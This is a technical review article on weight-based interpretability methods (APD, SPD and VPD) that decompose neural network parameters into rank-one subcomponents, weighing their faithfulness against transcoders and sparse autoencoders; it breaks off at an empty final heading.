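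We can build a small version of this in the toy model by placing a 2×2 identity matrix $I$, which passes $h$ on unchanged, between $W$ and $W^\top$. The matrix has rank two, so a genuine split needs two rank-one parts on almost every input. But we could instead make up five parts $w_c w_c^\top$, one for each corner of the pentagon. When feature $c$ is active alone, its part returns exactly $w_c$, so one part seems to be enough. The five parts add up to $2.5\,I$, and a filler part of $-1.5\,I$ brings the total back to $I$.

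When only the first feature is present, this false split gives the right output whether we keep all the parts or only the first. It gives the wrong output if we keep the first part and only some of the others. Keeping the first part and the filler gives $w_1 - 1.5\,w_1 = -0.5\,w_1$, and the network no longer detects the feature. Keeping the first and second parts gives $w_1 + 0.31\,w_2$, so the network outputs 0.31 of a second feature that isn't there. A method that tests many combinations will reject the false split. A method that only tests removing all the unneeded parts together will score it above the true split, because it uses one part per input instead of two.

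The third requirement also lets researchers combine explanations. Suppose the set $S_1$ contains the parts needed on one input and $S_2$ those needed on another. The union $S_1 \cup S_2$ includes both sets, so it must work on both inputs. In principle, researchers could start with explanations of single prompts, combine them into an account of how the network closes brackets, and then explain larger parts of its behaviour. With the lookup table, adding the parts for two data points generally gives the wrong output on both.

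### Attribution-based parameter decomposition

APD, from January 2025, was the first of these methods. Each part is a full set of weights for the network, so it can span several layers and have any rank. One term in the loss is the squared difference between the original weights and the sum of the parts.

APD uses gradients to estimate how much each part contributes to the output on a given input. It computes how the output would respond to a tiny change in each weight, and multiplies this by the weights in each part. It then keeps only the $k$ parts with the highest estimates, adds them up, runs the network with that sum as its weights, and trains the parts so that the output matches the original. In practice, APD sets the number of active parts for a whole batch of inputs, so some inputs can use more parts than others. A third loss term makes the active parts simpler by penalising their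 singular values, since a rank-one matrix has only one that isn't zero.

On the five-feature model, APD found parts that pointed almost exactly along the five columns, with an average cosine similarity of 0.998. The parts were only about 0.89 times their true length, a shrinkage similar to what the sparsity penalty causes in SAEs. Training was also very brittle, and the researchers had to adjust the attribution step to get this result. They then moved on to a version with 40 features in ten dimensions, where the method worked more reliably.

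They also tested a network that had learned to compute $x_i + \mathrm{ReLU}(x_i)$ for 100 inputs with only 50 neurons. APD found parts that each handled one input, although each used many neurons that it shared with other parts. To check whether the parts were independent, the researchers removed random halves of the parts that an input supposedly didn't need. Usually the output changed little, but some parts also handled a second input, and removing those caused larger errors. Training had not prevented this because it tested only one combination per input, with all the lower-ranked parts removed.

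The method's memory and compute requirements were a more immediate obstacle. If every part is as large as the network, 10,000 parts for a model with 67 million parameters would contain 670 billion numbers. The attribution step also needs a separate backward pass for each output, and a language model has tens of thousands of outputs.

Gradients can also fail to show which parts of a network matter. Suppose two parts contribute $a = 1$ and $b = 1$ to a network that computes $1 - \mathrm{ReLU}(1 - a - b)$. The output is 1, and a small change in either contribution has no effect, so the gradient is zero for both parts. But removing both parts changes the output to 0.

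In April 2025, Brianna Chrisman and colleagues proposed a different approach, local loss landscape decomposition (L3D), in *Identifying Sparsely Active Circuits Through Local Loss Landscape Decomposition*. L3D looks for a few directions in weight space that reconstruct the gradient on each input, rather than the weights themselves.

### Learning which parts can be removed

Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey (2025), in *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition*, replaced most of APD in June 2025. Their method, SPD, splits each weight matrix separately into rank-one matrices called subcomponents:

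$$W \approx \sum_{c=1}^{C} u_c v_c^\top.$$

A matrix with 768 rows and 3,072 columns has about 2.4 million entries, but each of its rank-one subcomponents can be stored as 3,840 numbers. The number of subcomponents, $C$, can exceed the rank of the matrix, as it must in the five-feature model. A mechanism that needs a higher rank or spans several matrices is represented by a group of subcomponents.

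SPD also drops the gradients and the choice of $k$. Instead, it defines the causal importance of a subcomponent on an input by how far one can shrink it without changing the network's output. A small network predicts this value, $g_c(x)$, as a number between 0 and 1. It should be possible to remove a subcomponent with $g_c(x) = 0$ and to shrink one with $g_c(x) = 0.3$ to 30% of its size. A subcomponent with $g_c(x) = 1$ has to stay as it is.

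Training tests these predictions by shrinking the subcomponents at random. For each one it draws a number $r_c$ between 0 and 1 and sets

$$m_c = g_c(x) + \big(1 - g_c(x)\big)\,r_c, \qquad W'(x) = \sum_{c=1}^{C} m_c\, u_c v_c^\top.$$

The number $m_c$, called a mask, can take any value from $g_c(x)$ to 1, so needed subcomponents stay on and unneeded ones vary freely. The network then runs with $W'(x)$ in place of $W$, and one term in the loss measures how far its output is from the original network's output. A second term does the same with only one matrix replaced at a time, which gives a less noisy signal. A third term keeps the sum of the subcomponents close to $W$, as in APD.

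With only these terms, the small networks could predict an importance of 1 for everything and never be wrong. So the last term penalises high predictions by adding up $|g_c(x)|^p$ over all subcomponents, for some positive $p$. During training, this lowers the predictions until the masks start to damage the output. The resulting errors raise some predictions again and reshape the subcomponents so that more of them can be removed.

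Splitting a needed subcomponent raises this penalty, whereas splitting a latent can lower the sparsity penalty of an SAE. With $p = 2$, an SAE could replace one latent of value 1 with two latents of value 0.5 in the same direction, and reduce the penalty from 1 to 0.5. If SPD splits a needed subcomponent into two halves, the network still needs both, so each half keeps an importance of about 1 and the penalty rises from about 1 to about 2.

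SPD recovered the five columns with a cosine similarity of 1.000 and 99% of their true length, so almost no shrinkage remained. The researchers had allowed 20 subcomponents, and the other 15 shrank to almost nothing. In the version with an identity matrix in the middle, where APD failed, SPD found the five columns and two subcomponents for the identity, rather than the false split with one part per feature. The two subcomponents are not meaningful individually, because $u u^\top + v v^\top = I$ for any two perpendicular unit vectors $u$ and $v$ in two dimensions. But the network needs both on almost every input, so a researcher could recognise them as a single mechanism of rank two.

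APD and SPD gave different results for the network that computes 100 functions with 50 neurons. Both split the MLP's input matrix into 100 parts, one for each function. APD also split the output matrix into 100 parts, while SPD found 50 subcomponents that were almost always active together. Bushnaq and colleagues think SPD is right and that APD used a bad value of $k$. They may well be correct, since SPD left less overlap between the parts. But they also say they didn't know in advance which answer to expect, so for the output matrix the toy model wasn't really a test with a known solution.

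SPD still needs tuning. When the importance penalty was too weak, several subcomponents were active for the same function. When it was too strong, the importances of needed subcomponents fell below 1, and the output matrix split into about 100 pieces again. *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* later traced most of that splitting to an implementation detail that let masks fall slightly below zero.

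### Small transformers

In SPD, each network that predicts a subcomponent's importance takes only one number as input, the subcomponent's reading $v_c \cdot h$ at the current token. That isn't enough for text. Christensen and Smith (2025), in *Decomposition of Small Transformer Models*, give the example "Sat by the river bank, the bank manager". A subcomponent of a value matrix may get the same reading from both occurrences of "bank", even though the second matters more for what comes after "manager". They therefore added a small attention layer, so that the prediction can use the other tokens too.

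Christensen and Smith also found a new way that the method can give misleading results. If researchers decompose a network on only a few sentences, most of its weights aren't needed, and training can use the spare subcomponents to build a new, smaller circuit. The subcomponents still add up to the original weights, but the active ones no longer show how the original network works. To prevent this, Christensen and Smith replace a random selection of matrices at each step and leave the others unchanged. Such a circuit relies on changes in several layers, so it fails whenever some of those layers are the original ones.

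Christensen and Smith also made a riskier addition, a loss with every mask set to exactly the predicted importance, with no random variation, because it helped training converge. *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* warns that a decomposition can easily get a nearly perfect score on this measure without capturing the network's computation. This doesn't invalidate their results, because they also kept the random masks, but a low value of this loss is weak evidence that a decomposition has captured the computation.

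Christensen and Smith first tested the method on a two-layer transformer trained to copy the token that had followed an earlier marker. The first layer has to record, at the token after the marker, what came before it. At the final marker, the second layer has to find that token and copy it. The decomposition found 11 subcomponents in the second layer's value matrix and one in each of the other query, key and value matrices. The subcomponents were active almost entirely at the positions where these two steps require them. Christensen and Smith think the second layer's value matrix needs more because it has to keep 128 possible tokens apart.

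The decomposed network's outputs matched the original's almost exactly, and so did its attention pattern in the second layer (KL divergence 0.002). Its attention pattern in the first layer differed somewhat (KL divergence 0.385), which is a reason to be cautious about the decomposition's account of the first step.

They also decomposed GPT-2 small on two sentences, one about Kobe Bryant and basketball and one about Tiger Woods and golf, and found 96 active subcomponents in total. Suppressing one or two rank-one directions in the first MLP made the model much less likely to name the right sport for one athlete, with little effect on the other. However, such counts understate what attention contributes, because a head with no active query or key subcomponents still attends equally to every position.

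### Choosing the worst masks

Adversarial parameter decomposition (VPD), which Goodfire published in May 2026 in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, extends SPD to a whole small language model with four layers and 67 million parameters. Its main change is to the masks. Random masks mostly test typical combinations, and a flaw may appear only in rare ones. For example, suppose ten particular subcomponents all have an importance of zero, and the output goes wrong only if all ten masks are below 0.1. Random draws will produce that combination about once in ten billion attempts.

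VPD therefore searches for bad combinations by gradient ascent, moving the values of $r_c$ in the direction that increases the error most while keeping each between 0 and 1. The search doesn't affect needed subcomponents, because their masks stay at 1 whatever $r_c$ is. Restarting the search at every training step would be slow, so each step continues from the previous step's values and makes three updates. The researchers found that training without this search left combinations that did much more damage than random ones. How strong the search should be is unsettled, because an unlimited search could also reject reasonable decompositions.

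VPD also keeps track of what its subcomponents leave out. In SPD, their sum only approximates $W$, and the masks never test the difference. VPD treats the difference as an additional part,

$$\Delta = W - \sum_{c=1}^{C} u_c v_c^\top,$$

so that the sum is exact by definition. $\Delta$ can have any rank, which would make it a convenient place to hide a complicated computation. To prevent this, VPD always gives it an importance of zero and shrinks it along with the other unneeded parts. If $\Delta$ contained anything the network relied on, the output would suffer.

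The complete loss has five terms:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{VPD}} = \beta_1 \mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{adversarial}} + \beta_2 \mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{random}} + \beta_3 \mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{importance}} + \beta_4 \mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{frequency}} + \beta_5 \mathcal{L}_{\Delta}.$$

The first two losses measure the KL divergence between the original model's predictions and those of the masked model, one using the worst masks the search has found and the other using random masks. Together they enforce the third requirement. The random masks also keep training from stalling early on and from concentrating on extreme cases at the expense of ordinary ones. For both losses, training replaces a random selection of the 24 weight matrices at each step, as Christensen and Smith had done.

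The importance term is a sum of $|g|^p$, as in SPD, averaged over all tokens. The exponent $p$ falls steadily from 2 to 0.4 during training. An importance of 0.5 adds 0.25 to the sum at the start and about 0.76 at the end, while an importance of 1 always adds 1. The term is therefore a smooth penalty that is easy to optimise at first, and by the end it is close to a count of the needed subcomponents.

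The frequency term is new, and it deals with a weakness in using rank as a measure of simplicity. The researchers noticed that some subcomponents did two unrelated jobs, one when their reading was strongly positive and another when it was strongly negative. Such a subcomponent still has rank one. Splitting it in two doesn't reduce the importance term, because one half or the other is needed just as often as the whole was. The frequency term charges more for subcomponents that the network needs often:

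$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{frequency}} = \frac{1}{N} \sum_c s_c \log_2(1 + s_c), \qquad s_c = \sum_{\text{tokens}} |g_c|^p,$$

where the outer sum covers the subcomponents of all matrices and $N$ is the number of tokens in the batch. If the network needs one subcomponent on 512 tokens, $s_c \log_2(1+s_c)$ is about 4,610. If two subcomponents with 256 tokens each do the same work, the total is about 4,100, so training has a reason to separate the two jobs.

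This term alone would also reward splitting a general mechanism into special cases, with the lookup table as the extreme result. The masked losses have to prevent that. The researchers justify the logarithm by arguing that a frequently used part must be stored more precisely to keep the total error down, but they chose it mainly because it worked, and they aren't confident it's the best choice.

The last term is the average squared entry of $\Delta$. In theory the masks already keep $\Delta$ from mattering, but they don't do so perfectly, so this term also makes $\Delta$ small.

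### The network that predicts importance

In VPD, a single transformer predicts all the importances. It takes the activations that go into all 24 weight matrices and outputs one value for each of 38,912 subcomponents at every token. Unlike the language model, it can attend to later tokens as well as earlier ones. This makes sense because whether a token's information matters often depends on what comes after it.

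This transformer's published dimensions imply about 540 million parameters, eight times as many as the model it helps to explain. A network that large could easily compute the answer itself and encode it in its choice of subcomponents, which is how the lookup table would operate in practice. The masks limit this because the transformer sets only a lower bound on each subcomponent's size, and the random draws or the search determine everything above that bound. If the transformer encoded an answer by leaving some subcomponents off, the masks would turn them back on. The transformer's size is therefore not a problem in itself, but the explanation is only as trustworthy as the search for bad masks.

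### From subcomponents to mechanisms

Since each subcomponent lies in one matrix, a mechanism that spans several matrices has to be a group of them. SPD's researchers grouped subcomponents by eye in their toy models. VPD has an explicit procedure, which starts with every subcomponent on its own and merges groups to reduce the cost

$$\sum_{i=1}^{k} n_i \big(\log_2 k + \alpha\, r_i\big).$$

Here $k$ is the number of groups, $n_i$ is the number of tokens on which the network needs group $i$, and $r_i$ is the number of subcomponents in that group. The logarithm is the number of bits needed to specify which group is active, and the other term represents how much matrix a researcher has to inspect. Suppose there are 10,000 groups, and two single subcomponents are needed equally often. If each is needed on half of the tokens where the other is needed, merging them lowers the total when $\alpha$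 is below about 6.6. If that share is 90%, the threshold rises to about 60. The researchers choose $\alpha$, so they partly choose how large a mechanism is. They didn't tune it carefully, and they rarely used the groups, because single subcomponents were usually interpretable.

Because VPD groups subcomponents only after training, it tests the cancelling parts A and B separately and may keep subcomponents that a method with built-in groups could leave out. If A and B belonged to one group, the method would only have to test whether it could shrink them together, and the pair would count as unneeded. The grouping also compares importances only at the same token. An induction head uses its query weights at one token and its key weights at an earlier one, so the procedure may never group the two halves of that mechanism.

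## Whether weight decomposition removes the four problems

The main test of VPD uses a four-layer language model that the method's developers trained. *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* decomposes all 24 of the model's attention and MLP matrices at once, but not the token vectors at the input and output, which make up about 39 million of its 67 million parameters. Of the 38,912 subcomponents allowed, 9,972 ended up in use, meaning their average importance was above one in a million. The network needs an average of 205 of these per token, or 2.1%.

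The 24 matrices can have up to 768 independent directions each, or 18,432 in total, so a list of 205 rank-one parts is a far shorter description than the weights. But a short list is useful only if it doesn't depend on arbitrary choices or leave out anything important.

### Feature splitting

VPD's masks should prevent splitting. If VPD split a component, the masks would partly switch the supposedly unneeded pieces back on and spoil the output, as they do with the false split of the identity matrix.

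To test this in practice, the developers trained VPD with half, the same, twice and four times as many subcomponents as in the main run, or about 19,000 to 156,000. All four runs ended up using between 6,500 and 7,000, with about the same sparsity and reconstruction quality. (The count is lower than 9,972 because it includes only subcomponents active at least once in a million tokens.) The transcoders they trained for comparison used nearly all of their latents, whether they had about 4,000 or 32,000.

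A larger dictionary might use more latents because it finds new features rather than because it splits old ones. To check for splitting, the developers compared the directions that units write to. They counted the units in a small decomposition that had more than one close match (cosine similarity above 0.5) in a large one. In the smaller per-layer transcoder, 57.0% of latents did. In the smallest VPD run, compared with the largest, only 2.7% of subcomponents did.

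The second figure is less impressive than it looks, because a unit with no match at all also counts as not split. Many VPD subcomponents probably have no match even in a run that differs only in its random seed. The developers trained each method from five seeds and measured the average cosine similarity between a unit and its best match in another run:

| Method | Average best match |
|---|---|
| Per-layer transcoder, trained on activations | 0.81 |
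| CLT, trained on activations | 0.61 |
| VPD, read directions | 0.52 |
| VPD, write directions | 0.48 |
| Per-layer transcoder, trained on the model's output | 0.44 |
| CLT, trained on the model's output | 0.35 |

Untrained subcomponents scored about 0.13. For VPD's whole rank-one matrices, which match only if both directions do, the average was 0.28, compared with 0.01 before training. So the number of subcomponents in use hardly depends on the capacity the researcher allows, but which ones VPD finds still depends a lot on the seed. The developers suggest that a network may have many equally faithful decompositions. That could be right, since any two perpendicular directions in a plane describe it equally well. The stable count is therefore good evidence against splitting, but it isn't evidence that VPD has found the one correct list.

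The developers say they have seen the same pattern in every model they have decomposed, including a two-layer model trained on simple stories. One apparent exception is the toy output matrix that Bushnaq and colleagues saw split into about 100 pieces under SPD. The developers attribute this to masks below zero. SPD's function for converting the predictor's raw output into an importance sloped slightly for negative inputs, so a raw output of −5 allowed a mask of −0.05. VPD's version stops at zero but still passes back a small gradient so that unused subcomponents can recover during training. The splitting largely disappeared after this change, which supports the developers' explanation but leaves room for another cause.

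Researchers still influence how finely VPD divides the weights when they set the strengths of its penalties. If the frequency penalty is too weak, VPD produces fewer subcomponents, and some of them do several unrelated jobs. If the importance penalty is too weak, too many subcomponents are active at once, and if it is too strong, the reconstruction collapses. The developers say this penalty's strength is one of the settings that need the most tuning. The capacity test held these settings fixed, so it doesn't show how much the decomposition would change if someone else tuned them.

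### Absorption in the weights

Counting the subcomponents in use can't reveal absorption, in which a specific unit takes over the work of a general one on some inputs. VPD's requirements don't rule it out either. Take the earlier example again, in which the activation is $p$ for most S words and $p + c$ for "short". Suppose that a weight matrix $W$ reads only these two directions. It can be split into two rank-one parts in either of these ways:

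$$W = (Wp)\,p^\top + (Wc)\,c^\top, \qquad W = (Wp)\,(p-c)^\top + \big(W(p+c)\big)\,c^\top.$$

Both sums equal $W$ exactly. On S words other than "short", each split needs only its first part, because the second part outputs zero. On "short", the first split needs both parts, but the second split needs only its second part. Its first part has an inner product of $(p-c)\cdot(p+c) = 0$ with the input, so masking that part by any amount doesn't change the output. The second split therefore has a lower importance penalty, and it passes every test that VPD applies. A researcher who used it would find that the "starts with S" part is unneeded on "short", just as in an SAE with absorption.

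The advantage disappears if the two features vary in size. If $p$ has size 0.8 and $c$ has size 1, the first part of the second split has the value −0.2, and the network needs both parts again. So experiments must determine whether VPD absorbs general mechanisms into specific ones in a real model.

Two key subcomponents in the language model's second layer would be good to test. One responds to "it", and the other responds most strongly to "there", but also to "here" and "it". Both help the model recognise phrases such as "it is" and "there is". In the phrase "make it probable", the mechanism that uses the first subcomponent detects "it", but the one that uses the second does not. The network may really have two overlapping detectors, or VPD may have divided a general detector and a specific one in a convenient but misleading way.

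### Where the unexplained part goes

VPD's parts add up to the weights exactly once $\Delta$ is included, so nothing is missing from the sum. But an explanation of a particular prediction includes only the subcomponents that the network supposedly needs, and dropping the others has a cost. The developers measured the model's loss with different parts switched on, and converted each loss into the share of pretraining at which the original model had reached it:

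| Parts switched on | Loss | Pretraining compute |
|---|---|---|
| The original model | 2.71 | 100% |
| All subcomponents, without $\Delta$ | 2.72 | 82.4% |
| Needed subcomponents, others at random strengths | 2.84 | 26.9% |
| Only those with importance above 0 | 2.94 | 11.8% |
| Only those with importance above 0.1 | 2.95 | 11.3% |
| Each scaled by its importance | 2.99 | 9.4% |
| Only those with importance above 0.5 | 3.02 | 8.0% |

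The loss rises from 2.72 with all the supposedly unneeded subcomponents on to 2.84 with them at random strengths and 2.94 with all of them off. If they were really unneeded, the loss would stay the same. The total rise of 0.22 means that the probability the model gives to the correct next token falls by about a fifth (as a geometric average). So the subcomponents that the explanation leaves out together contribute to the model's predictions, even if each one matters little on its own. The unexplained part has moved from the activations to the weights that the explanation omits.

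The developers compare these results favourably with the SAE that Gao and colleagues trained on GPT-4, which recovered about 10% of the pretraining compute. VPD's range of 8% to 27% has the advantage of covering a whole model, while the SAE replaced the activations of a single layer. But the top of the range comes from random masks, which leave the unneeded subcomponents on at about half strength. Using only the needed ones recovers 8% to 12%. The developers also warn that comparing the measure across models assumes the models used their training compute about equally well. Paulo and Belrose's 10% for an SAE and 25% for a transcoder come from a model closer in size, though also from a single layer. Like theirs, VPD's figures are probably too high because they come from comparisons with a partly trained model.

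The gap in VPD's reconstruction comes partly from its stricter method. Its training loss excludes the score obtained by using only the needed subcomponents, because training on that score can produce the right output without the right computation. Transcoders and SAEs, by contrast, train directly on reconstruction.

The omitted weights are also easier to study than an SAE's error. Most of them belong to subcomponents with known read and write directions, so a researcher can switch groups of subcomponents back on and see which groups restore a prediction. The developers also propose a predictor that assigns each subcomponent the level of detail at which it enters an explanation. A short explanation would contain only the most important subcomponents, and longer ones would add more subcomponents and recover more of the model's performance.

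For some matrices, however, the explanation covers very few of the available directions. The query matrix in the second layer could have a rank of up to 768, but only 15 of its 512 rank-one subcomponents are in use, and together these have a rank of at most 15. The rest of the matrix lies in subcomponents that are hardly ever important and in $\Delta$, which must hold part of it if the matrix's rank exceeds 512. Leaving out the rest could be harmless, because trained matrices may contain a lot that the model doesn't use. The only evidence for this is how little the output changes when the masks remove it, and the table shows that the change across the whole model isn't negligible.

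The activations inside the network change too. When the developers used the importances themselves as masks, the average squared error in the hidden activations was 0.85, about twice the 0.41 they measured with random masks. Penalising this error in the loss lowered the random-mask figure only to 0.33. They argue that a perfect match would be undesirable, because the activations contain interference between overlapping features that doesn't affect the output. End-to-end SAEs had a similar mismatch. VPD is less likely to reach the output by a different route, because every part of the masked network comes from the original weights, but matching the output well still doesn't show that the intermediate steps are the same.

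### One mechanism in several attention heads

VPD treats every matrix it decomposes the same way, so the researcher doesn't have to choose a layer or decide between the residual stream and an MLP's output. It also splits the query and key matrices, so it can address why a head attends where it does. Attribution graphs don't address this because they hold attention patterns fixed.

A subcomponent of the query matrix reads one direction of the residual stream and writes to the queries of all six heads in its layer. The same is true of keys. For head $a$, the attention score between a query at position $t$ and a key at position $s$ is then a sum over pairs of subcomponents,

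$$\sum_{c,\,c'} (v_c \cdot h_t)\;\big(u_c^{a}\big)^{\top} R_{t-s}\, u_{c'}^{a}\;(v_{c'} \cdot h_s),$$

where $v_c$ and $v_{c'}$ are read directions, $u_c^a$ and $u_{c'}^a$ are the parts of the write directions that belong to head $a$, and the matrix $R_{t-s}$ represents the distance between the two positions. The middle factor depends only on the weights and the distance. The second layer has 15 query subcomponents and 48 key subcomponents in use, so there are at most 720 pairs for all texts, not counting the weights that the explanation leaves out. A dictionary can give thousands of pairs for just two positions.

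The largest query and key subcomponents in that layer interact most strongly at short distances. The network needs the query subcomponent on 96.7% of tokens and the key subcomponent on 99.8%. One head in the layer puts about 60% of its attention on the previous token, and a researcher who studied heads one at a time would call it the "previous token head". But the same two subcomponents also act in other heads. When the developers removed the query subcomponent, attention to recent tokens fell sharply in every head that had attended strongly to them. Removing any other query subcomponent had no visible effect. This is good evidence that a single mechanism controls attention to recent tokens in several heads.

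A second key subcomponent responds to punctuation, brackets and line breaks, and is necessary on about 16% of tokens. It pairs with the same query to make various heads attend to the most recent of these boundaries, some over short distances and one over much longer ones.

The developers also show that almost all query and key subcomponents in this layer have some weight in every head. They treat this as weak evidence, and it may be even weaker than they suggest, because VPD's loss doesn't discourage a subcomponent from having weight in heads that don't use it. But VPD can find more local subcomponents, such as a query subcomponent that responds to "is", "seems" and similar verbs and has most of its weight in two heads.

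That subcomponent also shows what the importances add. It reads a strong signal on most verbs of this kind, but is usually necessary only when "it", "there" or "here" comes before the verb. A query has an effect only if a key matches it, and the two key subcomponents for "it" and "there" provide that match. An attribution graph with fixed attention would show only that the head attended to "there". The subcomponents explain why it did. They also explain a mistake, in which the same match makes a verb attend to an unrelated "it" in an earlier sentence.

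### Mechanisms that span several matrices

The mechanism for "there is" uses a key at "there" and a query at "is". VPD groups subcomponents only by their importance at the same token, so it would probably leave the key and query parts in separate groups, like those of an induction head.

Grouping works better when the parts act at the same token, as in the developers' study of bracket closing. Given the text `< u , v`, the model assigns `>` a probability of 0.547. The second layer copies information about the opening bracket to the position of `v`. The third layer uses a query that depends partly on this information to locate an opening bracket, then copies more details about it. When the developers removed the third layer's attention output subcomponents at `v`, the model still predicted a closing bracket but could no longer select the right type. The probability of `>` fell to 0.02, and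 that of `)` rose from 0.079 to 0.279.

The grouping procedure can connect layers: it put one subcomponent from the second layer's value matrix and two from the third layer's in the same group, and all three respond to left angle brackets. But the developers had to trace the rest of the circuit by hand. They estimated how strongly each subcomponent affected the next by multiplying a gradient on this prompt by the earlier subcomponent's activation and importance. VPD covers every layer and the attention patterns, but these gradients change from text to text, as they do with SAEs, so it doesn't provide links between MLP subcomponents that stay the same for every input.

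The bracket circuit also contains apparent repeats. Of the fourteen attention output subcomponents that matter at `v` in the third layer, eight respond inside or on angle brackets, or to similar markup. They may be parts of one high-rank mechanism or differ in ways that matter to later layers. Unlike the repeats that separate SAEs find, these are different pieces of the weights, but a researcher still has to work out whether they have different functions.

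### How VPD compares with transcoders

The developers compared VPD with per-layer transcoders and CLTs for the same model. They replaced all four MLPs at once, keeping only the active units, and measured the rise in loss. Because active units aren't equivalent across methods, the developers counted them in three ways.

1. They counted the active latents in each transcoder and the active subcomponents in each weight matrix.
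2. They counted the units that help reconstruct each MLP's output. This takes account of the fact that VPD divides an MLP into two matrices and that a CLT latent writes to several layers.
3. They counted the parameters in all the active units. A VPD subcomponent in one of this model's MLPs has 3,840 numbers, and a per-layer transcoder latent has 1,536. A CLT latent has between 1,536 and 3,840, depending on how many layers it writes to.

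Under all three counts, VPD raised the loss less than transcoders did at the same sparsity. The comparison favours VPD in one respect, as its developers acknowledge, because VPD is trained to minimise errors in the model's output, while ordinary transcoders are trained to match activations and are evaluated on the output only afterwards.

To correct for this, the developers trained new transcoders to match the model's output. They did this in three ways. In one, all the MLPs were replaced and each transcoder received inputs that already contained the errors of earlier ones. In another, all were replaced but each received the original model's inputs. In the third, they replaced one layer at a time. They then tested the transcoders both in the setting used for training and in a different one. The figures below are increases in loss for per-layer transcoders:

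| Setting used in training | Tested in the same setting | Tested in a different setting |
|---|---|---|
| Inputs with earlier errors | 0.32 at best | 1.6 to 2.2 |
| Original inputs | 0.18 at best | 2.9 to 3.5 |
| One layer at a time | 0.13 to 0.19 | 0.56 to 0.99 |

VPD raised the loss by 0.32 to 0.42 in all three settings. Its general advantage therefore disappears once the training objectives match, and the best transcoders do better than VPD in the setting they were trained for. With 16 active latents, for example, transcoders trained on original inputs raised the loss by about 0.23 in that setting, compared with 0.42 for VPD.

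In unfamiliar settings, however, the transcoders did far worse, which wouldn't happen if each one copied its MLP's computation. This suggests that they learned to compensate for one another's errors, or worked only when such errors were absent. The result is some of the best evidence that a transcoder can have a low loss without being faithful to the layer it replaces.

The test is weaker evidence that VPD is faithful, because VPD's training replaces a random selection of matrices at every step, which prepares it for all three settings. Hu and colleagues' transcoders benefited similarly from training with a mix of original and imitated layers. A fairer test would train the competing methods with the same variety.

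The comparison is also uneven because VPD trained on about 13 billion tokens (400,000 steps of 64 texts with 512 tokens each), while each transcoder trained on 500 million. More text might not have helped the transcoders much, since Ghosh and colleagues found that SAEs come close to their final loss early in training. VPD's rise of 0.32 to 0.42 is also hard to reconcile with the earlier figures for the whole model. Masking all 24 matrices by the same rule raised the loss by only 0.23, and masking the MLPs alone should do less damage. The developers don't explain the difference, so the pattern across settings is more reliable than the exact numbers.

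The developers ran all of these tests themselves. Bart Bussmann, who trained the transcoders, already had experience with sparse dictionaries from working with Leask on the SAE stitching study. The team has released its code and training logs, so other groups can repeat the tests or tune the transcoders differently.

### Whether the subcomponents are readable

To compare readability, the developers gave a language model several texts that activate a unit and one that doesn't, and asked it to find the odd one out. Guessing would succeed 20% of the time. VPD's subcomponents scored about as well as latents from ordinary transcoders, and better than latents from transcoders trained on the decomposed network's output.

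VPD reached this level only after its developers ignored importances below 0.1, which greatly improved its scores. They justify the cutoff by noting that it raises the model's loss only from 2.94 to 2.95. This defence is reasonable because the ignored activity contributes little to the reconstruction.

The scores are weaker evidence about the weights than they seem, because the test selects texts by predicted importance, which can depend on the whole text, and not by how strongly the subcomponent reads the activation. For instance, the query subcomponent for verbs looks like a detector of "it is" and "there is" when judged by importance, but like a detector of such verbs in general when judged by how strongly it reads the activation. Both descriptions are useful, but only the second describes what the rank-one matrix does on its own. Heap and colleagues found with SAEs that readable units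 can also appear in networks with random weights, so readability alone wouldn't show that the units are mechanisms.

Many subcomponents have clear roles, such as one for coordinating conjunctions and another for closing brackets in code and mathematics, but others don't. One in the first layer's MLP responds to women's names and to texts about women, but also to a range of scientific contexts. The language model that labelled the subcomponents described another as having no clear pattern. Its labels for two query subcomponents omitted that they mostly respond to positions near the start of the text. The developers found cleaner subcomponents and circuits in their model of simple stories, which covers a much narrower range of text.

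## Whether the parts found in the weights are the mechanisms

For SPD, Bushnaq and colleagues listed the properties they wanted in a set of parts and defined a network's mechanisms as any parts that have them. *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* only calls parts with its four properties "strong candidates" for mechanisms, and a footnote adds that one would first have to accept that networks outside toy models have such mechanisms. VPD may therefore fall short either because its subcomponents lack the properties or because they have them but still aren't the parts that carry out the network's steps.

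### Searching for harmful combinations

VPD's most demanding requirement is that the output stay the same no matter how the supposedly unneeded subcomponents are shrunk. Its developers tested this on 128 texts of 512 tokens each, using a gradient search to look for the combination of reductions that changed the model's predictions most. The KL divergence from the original predictions was 0.83 after 20 search steps, 1.35 after 40, 3.84 after 80, 25.3 after 160 and 40.2 after 320. For comparison, *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* reports about 67 when all the decomposed matrices are set to zero.

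A divergence of 0.83 means that the altered model gives tokens less than half their original probability, on a geometric average weighted by the original model's probabilities. At 3.84 it gives them about a fiftieth. The zeroed network's divergence of 67 is a poor reference point for the larger values. That network's residual stream holds only the current token's own vector, and the model uses the same vectors to score its outputs, so it probably assigns a very high probability to repeating the current token. A model that gave all 50,277 tokens the same probability would have a divergence of at most $\ln 50{,}277 \approx 10.8$. After 160 steps, then, the search has made the model much worse than uniform guessing by changing only subcomponents that VPD classifies as unneeded.

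The developers acknowledge that the decomposition is "clearly not at all robust" to searches of this length, but they argue that complete robustness would be the wrong goal. In a network with superposition, idle circuits still add a little noise to the output. Suppose 10,000 of them each move some output by 0.001, up or down at random. Together they typically move it by about 0.1, which the network can tolerate. But removing exactly the circuits that push it down would leave about 5,000 pushing it up, and the output would move by about 5. Under a strict reading of the requirement, all 10,000 would therefore count as needed on every input, although the network isn't using any of them in the ordinary sense.

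The developers suggest a practical standard instead, based on the removals a researcher would actually want to perform. For example, a researcher who wanted to erase a model's knowledge of biology might remove the subcomponents that matter on biology texts and hope that everything else stays the same. Those subcomponents are very unlikely to line up with the noise on a text about law, and if they did, the model would do worse only on that text. The developers concede that, under this standard, idle circuits are still slightly involved in the computation, so a description that omits them is only "mostly" faithful.

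I find the argument convincing for the toy case, but it fits the measured figures less well.

The developers restricted the search to one setting per subcomponent for the whole batch, so it couldn't tune the settings to single texts. They did this so that it would find systematic flaws and not noise. With about 39,000 settings and 65,536 tokens, the settings could still be partly tuned to the batch, and running the harmful combination on fresh texts would show how much. If the damage carried over, noise could not explain it. The developers suspect that a much more robust decomposition is achievable, and they don't know whether this one is robust enough for explanations of single prompts to combine into an account of the whole model.

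### Six subcomponents that predict "her"

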